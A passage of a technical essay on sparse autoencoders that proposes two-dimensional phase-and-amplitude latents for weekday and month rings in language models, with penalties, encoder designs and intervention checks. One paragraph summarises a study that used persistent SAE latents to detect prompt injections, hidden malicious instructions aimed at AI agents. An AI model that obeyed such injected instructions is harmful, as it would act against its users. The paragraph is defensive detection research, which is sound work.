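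Grouping also means that recording which elements are active takes fewer bits. Specifying 20 active pairs out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while specifying 40 active latents out of 8,192 takes 361. When Fel and colleagues counted all the bits needed to describe the activations of the vision model DINOv3, orthonormal groups of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

### Tokens do not move smoothly through the week

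Olshausen and colleagues included the smoothness penalty so that the two pictures of an element would show the same feature before and after a transformation in time. In video, an edge in one frame is usually still there in the next, slightly displaced. But in the phrase "from Monday to Friday", the phase jumps by 206° in two tokens, and the word between "Monday" and "Friday" isn't a weekday.

Keeping the smoothness penalty would distort the amplitudes. If a weekday has a response of length 1 on one token and zero on its neighbours, the settings used earlier (λₛ = 0.2 and λₜ = 0.5) reduce its amplitude from 0.8 without the penalty to 0.29 with it. The penalty also gives each neighbouring token an amplitude of 0.03, although neither names a day.

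Without the slowness penalty, the model may not group the weekdays in one element, even though similar models learned quadrature pairs from still images. Photographs show edges at every intermediate position, whereas there are only seven weekdays. Suppose one element represents Monday at a phase of 0° and the unrelated word "copper" at 90°. If the two never occur together, the element reconstructs both exactly, and the sparsity penalty is the same as if Monday shared a plane with the other days. The penalty is also no higher when the seven days use seven different elements than when they share one. Sharing frees six elements for other uses, but that is a small gain in a dictionary of thousands.

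This seems to be a real risk, because most of the pairs that Młynarski learned from speech did not represent a shift in time. Something other than the sparsity penalty probably has to bring the seven days together.

### Clusters, offsets and extra dimensions

A free phase makes every angle equally likely, but Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays in Llama form seven clusters. A prior proportional to e^(k cos 7(φ − μ)), analogous to the two-peaked prior for image filters, would have seven evenly spaced peaks. The gaps between neighboring clusters range from 44.3° to 59.8°. The widest gap is 8.4° more than the even spacing of 51.4°, so at least one of the two days beside it would be 4.2° or more from its peak.

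Uneven gaps also affect the turn for "three days later". Three neighbouring gaps within that range could add up to between 133° and 179°, so a turn of 154.3° could miss the target day by about 25°, roughly half the distance to the next day. Using the measured phase of each day is safer for interventions than using the formula 2πk/7.

The plane of a two-dimensional element passes through the origin, but the ring's centre might not be at the origin. Suppose the centre of a ring of radius 1 is displaced by 0.5 towards Monday. Monday's amplitude is then 1.5 and Thursday's is 0.59, and Thursday's phase is 133° instead of 154°. In the Anthropic note, Olah points out that a bias can shift the zero point of all features. But the bias b is the same on every token, so it can't centre the weekday ring and the month ring separately. Each element could have its own offset vector, added only when that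 element is active, which would also fit the cone-like ring in GPT-2.

Some rings need more than one plane. Fel and colleagues used a 16-dimensional group to represent curves of every orientation in InceptionV1, and divided its output into waves with one, two, three or more cycles per full turn. The first three made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so a single plane would have missed about two fifths of it. When they replaced everything except the one-cycle wave with noise of equal strength, the two- and three-cycle waves each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so the extra waves were not an artefact of the method.

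Seven weekday vectors span at most six dimensions once their average is subtracted. These dimensions can be split into three planes, with one, two and three cycles per week. Moving three days later corresponds to rotations of one, two and three times 154.3° within these planes. The second layer of Cadieu and Olshausen's model learned rotations with the same kind of proportions for image motion, so it could in principle link the three weekday planes, provided the training data contain meaningful changes of day.

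### Setting the zero and the direction

In the image model, one can look at an element's pictures and watch them move as the phase changes, but a decoder vector with thousands of coordinates can't be interpreted by looking at it. Fel and colleagues rotate each group to its principal components, but an ideal ring varies equally in every direction, so it has no preferred axes.

The zero and direction therefore have to come from labelled examples. If an element gives Monday a phase of 250°, Tuesday 197° and Wednesday 148°, the phase falls as the week advances. Reversing the sign and adding 250° gives 0°, 53° and 102°. With all seven days, one would choose the sign s (1 or −1) and the shift θ that maximise

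Σₖ cos(s φ̂ₖ + θ − 2πk/7)

where φ̂ₖ is the average phase the element gives to day k. The labels set the scale after training and don't influence the dictionary.

### Matched prompts instead of frames

A set of sentences that differ only in the day they name could replace a short movie clip. In the sets that Gupta and colleagues built from web text, the ring had largely the same orientation in every context, so they could compare sets without first rotating the rings to align them. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise subtracted the average within each sentence before plotting the rings of days and months in Mistral 7B.

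To use these sets in training, one could add a penalty on differences in amplitude within each set:

η Σₖ (aₖ − ā)²

Here aₖ is an element's amplitude when the sentence contains day k, ā is its average amplitude over the seven versions of the sentence, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If each day has its own element with an amplitude of 0.8, each element adds 0.55η to the penalty, for a total of 3.8η. The penalty is zero if one plane represents all seven days at equal amplitude. It therefore favors representing the days in a shared plane, which the sparsity penalty does not.

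The penalty does not use the order of the days, so if the phases come out in calendar order, that is evidence about the language model. Requiring the phase to advance by a constant amount from each day to the next would make training easier, but it would impose that order.

This approach requires someone to supply the list of days, so it can't discover unknown rings without a way to find interchangeable words. An element that only represents "some weekday", with the same phase for all seven, also has zero penalty. Subtracting the average of the seven versions removes that solution, but the dictionary is then trained on differences between activations instead of the activations themselves.

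### Persistence across tokens

Another substitute keeps the order of the tokens but requires only that some features persist across many tokens. For example, in a story set on a Monday, the day may remain relevant for many sentences that don't mention it.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first looked for persistence in ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the model's activations still pointed in a latent's decoder direction after that latent had been active. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts assembled from sentences of different documents. Earlier latents also helped reconstruct later activations, but only in the natural documents. Some persistence therefore comes from the document beyond the current sentence.

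Their autoencoder gives each latent a state s that carries over from token to token:

sⱼ(t) = ρⱼ sⱼ(t−1) + (1 − ρⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The encoder computes aⱼ from the current token, and the decoder uses the state sⱼ. Each latent has its own learned persistence ρⱼ, up to 0.999. At ρ = 0, the latent behaves like one in an ordinary SAE. At ρ = 0.99, half of the state remains after 69 tokens.

Cadieu and Olshausen's smoothness penalty has the same strength for every element, so it shrinks brief features along with lasting ones. In the persistent design, a latent for a word that lasts one token can learn a low ρ.

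Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs. On Pythia it explained 93% of the variance, compared with 94% for BatchTopK, and on Gemma both explained 73%. Most latents had short memories, and the slowest 1% mainly represented the topic. On exam questions from different subjects joined end to end, a simple classifier using only the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. The slow latents were harder to explain in words, with scores of 0.79 to 0.84, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for the fastest half.

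Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They trained classifiers on the latents at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. The classifier using fast latents was more accurate at first but fell towards chance, while the one using slow latents lost less accuracy. Steering along the slow latents had the largest effect on whether Gemma reported an injection. But Gemma was only given transcripts of another model's actions, so the test doesn't show that such states influence the agent itself.

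It is unclear whether a weekday element would be fast or slow. The fast latents were relatively more active on nouns, and the slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Weekday names are nouns, so an element that responds to them would probably be fast. But Gupta and colleagues could identify the day from the full stop at the end of their test sentences about uncertain days, so information about the day lasts at least that long.

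Each latent in this design has one direction. Extending the design to pairs of directions needs care, because averaging the two coordinates can produce a phase that matches no day in the text. Suppose the state averages them with ρ = 0.5, and Monday is followed immediately by Thursday. The state becomes (−0.20, 0.22), with an amplitude of 0.30 and a phase of 133°, which is between Wednesday and Thursday. Averaging only the amplitude and taking the phase from the latest day avoids this, giving an amplitude of 0.75 at Thursday's phase. Nobody seems to have tried either version.

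### A two-dimensional latent with a single-pass encoder

The encoder can work with two coordinates and calculate amplitude and phase afterwards. For each element it computes two numbers and their length,

p = W(h − b), r = √(p₁² + p₂²)

and applies the joint threshold:

(u, v) = max(1 − θ/r, 0) × (p₁, p₂)

The decoder adds u dᴿ + v dᴵ to the reconstruction. If p is (−0.72, −0.35), its length is 0.8. With θ = 0.2, the result is (−0.54, −0.26), which is Friday at an amplitude of 0.6. Training would minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the amplitudes, and could also include the matched-prompt penalty.

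Fel and colleagues use the same threshold in one of their designs, where a single pass amounts to one step of sparse coding's iterative search.

The two coordinates must be allowed to be negative. Otherwise each element would cover only a quarter of its plane, and in the weekday model that quarter contains only Monday and Tuesday. Fel and colleagues found that this restriction limited SMixAE, a related autoencoder. On artificial data, allowing negative values and selecting whole groups by length raised the share of variance it recovered from 71% to 85%.

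Several choices remain untested for weekdays:

- Each pair could be orthonormal, which guarantees a circle, or free to trace an ellipse. Fel and colleagues found that restoring orthonormality every 20 training steps was enough.
- The code could keep a fixed number of elements or use the threshold. On DINOv3, groups of 16 dimensions used only about 17% of their width with the threshold, compared with about 60% or more when the number of active groups was fixed. If the same happened to a pair, it would collapse into a line.
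- An element could have an offset vector or extra planes. Narrowing SASA's groups to two dimensions lost most of their advantage on families of related words, so a single plane may be too small.

Artificial data would be a sensible place to start, but two circles in separate planes are too easy a test. Engels and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on such data. Nearly every active latent lay in one plane or the other, and clustering the latents' directions separated the two groups perfectly, so a two-dimensional latent can't improve on that result. A harder test would have seven uneven clusters, an off-centre ring and many unrelated words to represent with the same elements. The fair comparison is with an ordinary SAE whose latents are clustered after training.

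### Checks that would show success

1. One element is active for all seven days and for few other words. Its phase must also differ between days, since a detector for "any weekday" would otherwise pass.
2. The average phases follow calendar order in sentences that were not used for training. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reversals, so a random arrangement passes once in 360 tries. In a dictionary of 4,096 elements that all responded to the seven days, about 11 would pass by luck. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.
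3. The amplitude is the same for every day in matched sentences. It should fall when the sentence leaves the day in doubt, as the distance from the ring's centre did in Llama.
4. Turning the phase by 154.3° makes the model behave as if the text had named a day three days later.

An element could pass the first three checks because of word statistics alone. The word-list autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues involve no language model, yet they also produced a ring of weekdays when trained on a second text collection, OpenWebText. The fourth check is the most important because it tests whether the language model uses the phase.

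One would run that check by replacing the element's contribution with a copy at the new phase and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In "Two days from Friday is", a turn of 154.3° changes Friday to Monday, so the answer should change from Sunday to Wednesday. A turn of −154.3° should give Thursday. A change of the same size in a random plane should have little effect.

Questions like this suit the test better than ordinary sentences. In Gupta and colleagues' arithmetic prompts, weekday names had 74% of the probability for the next token, compared with 2% after sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If the days are separate states, a rotation of half a day at an early layer might change very little, and that shouldn't count as a failure.

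Dalili and Mahdavi have already shown that moving Mistral's activations around the rings changes the predicted days and months. But they moved the activations themselves, not the phase within one of SASA's learned groups.

### Shared mathematics or documented influence

No published study appears to have trained Cadieu and Olshausen's model on a language model's activations. The model therefore shares its mathematics with the work on weekdays and months, but there is no documented evidence that this work derived from it. Dalili and Mahdavi base their groups on the rings that researchers had already found in language models. For persistence, Luo and colleagues refer to slow feature analysis, an older method that looks for slowly changing features.

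The clearest documented connection is in vision. Fel and colleagues cite Cadieu and Olshausen's 2012 model as an ancestor of their grouped autoencoders, along with independent subspace analysis and the energy model. They write that these earlier models, unlike theirs, discard the direction within each subspace. That is true of the energy model, but Cadieu and Olshausen's model keeps the direction as its phase and learns how it changes. Fel and colleagues therefore miss the closest similarity between the two designs.

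Fel and colleagues also suspect that grouping directions, as their approach does, is not enough for language or video. They suggest that where a representation has temporal structure, the autoencoder should have it too.
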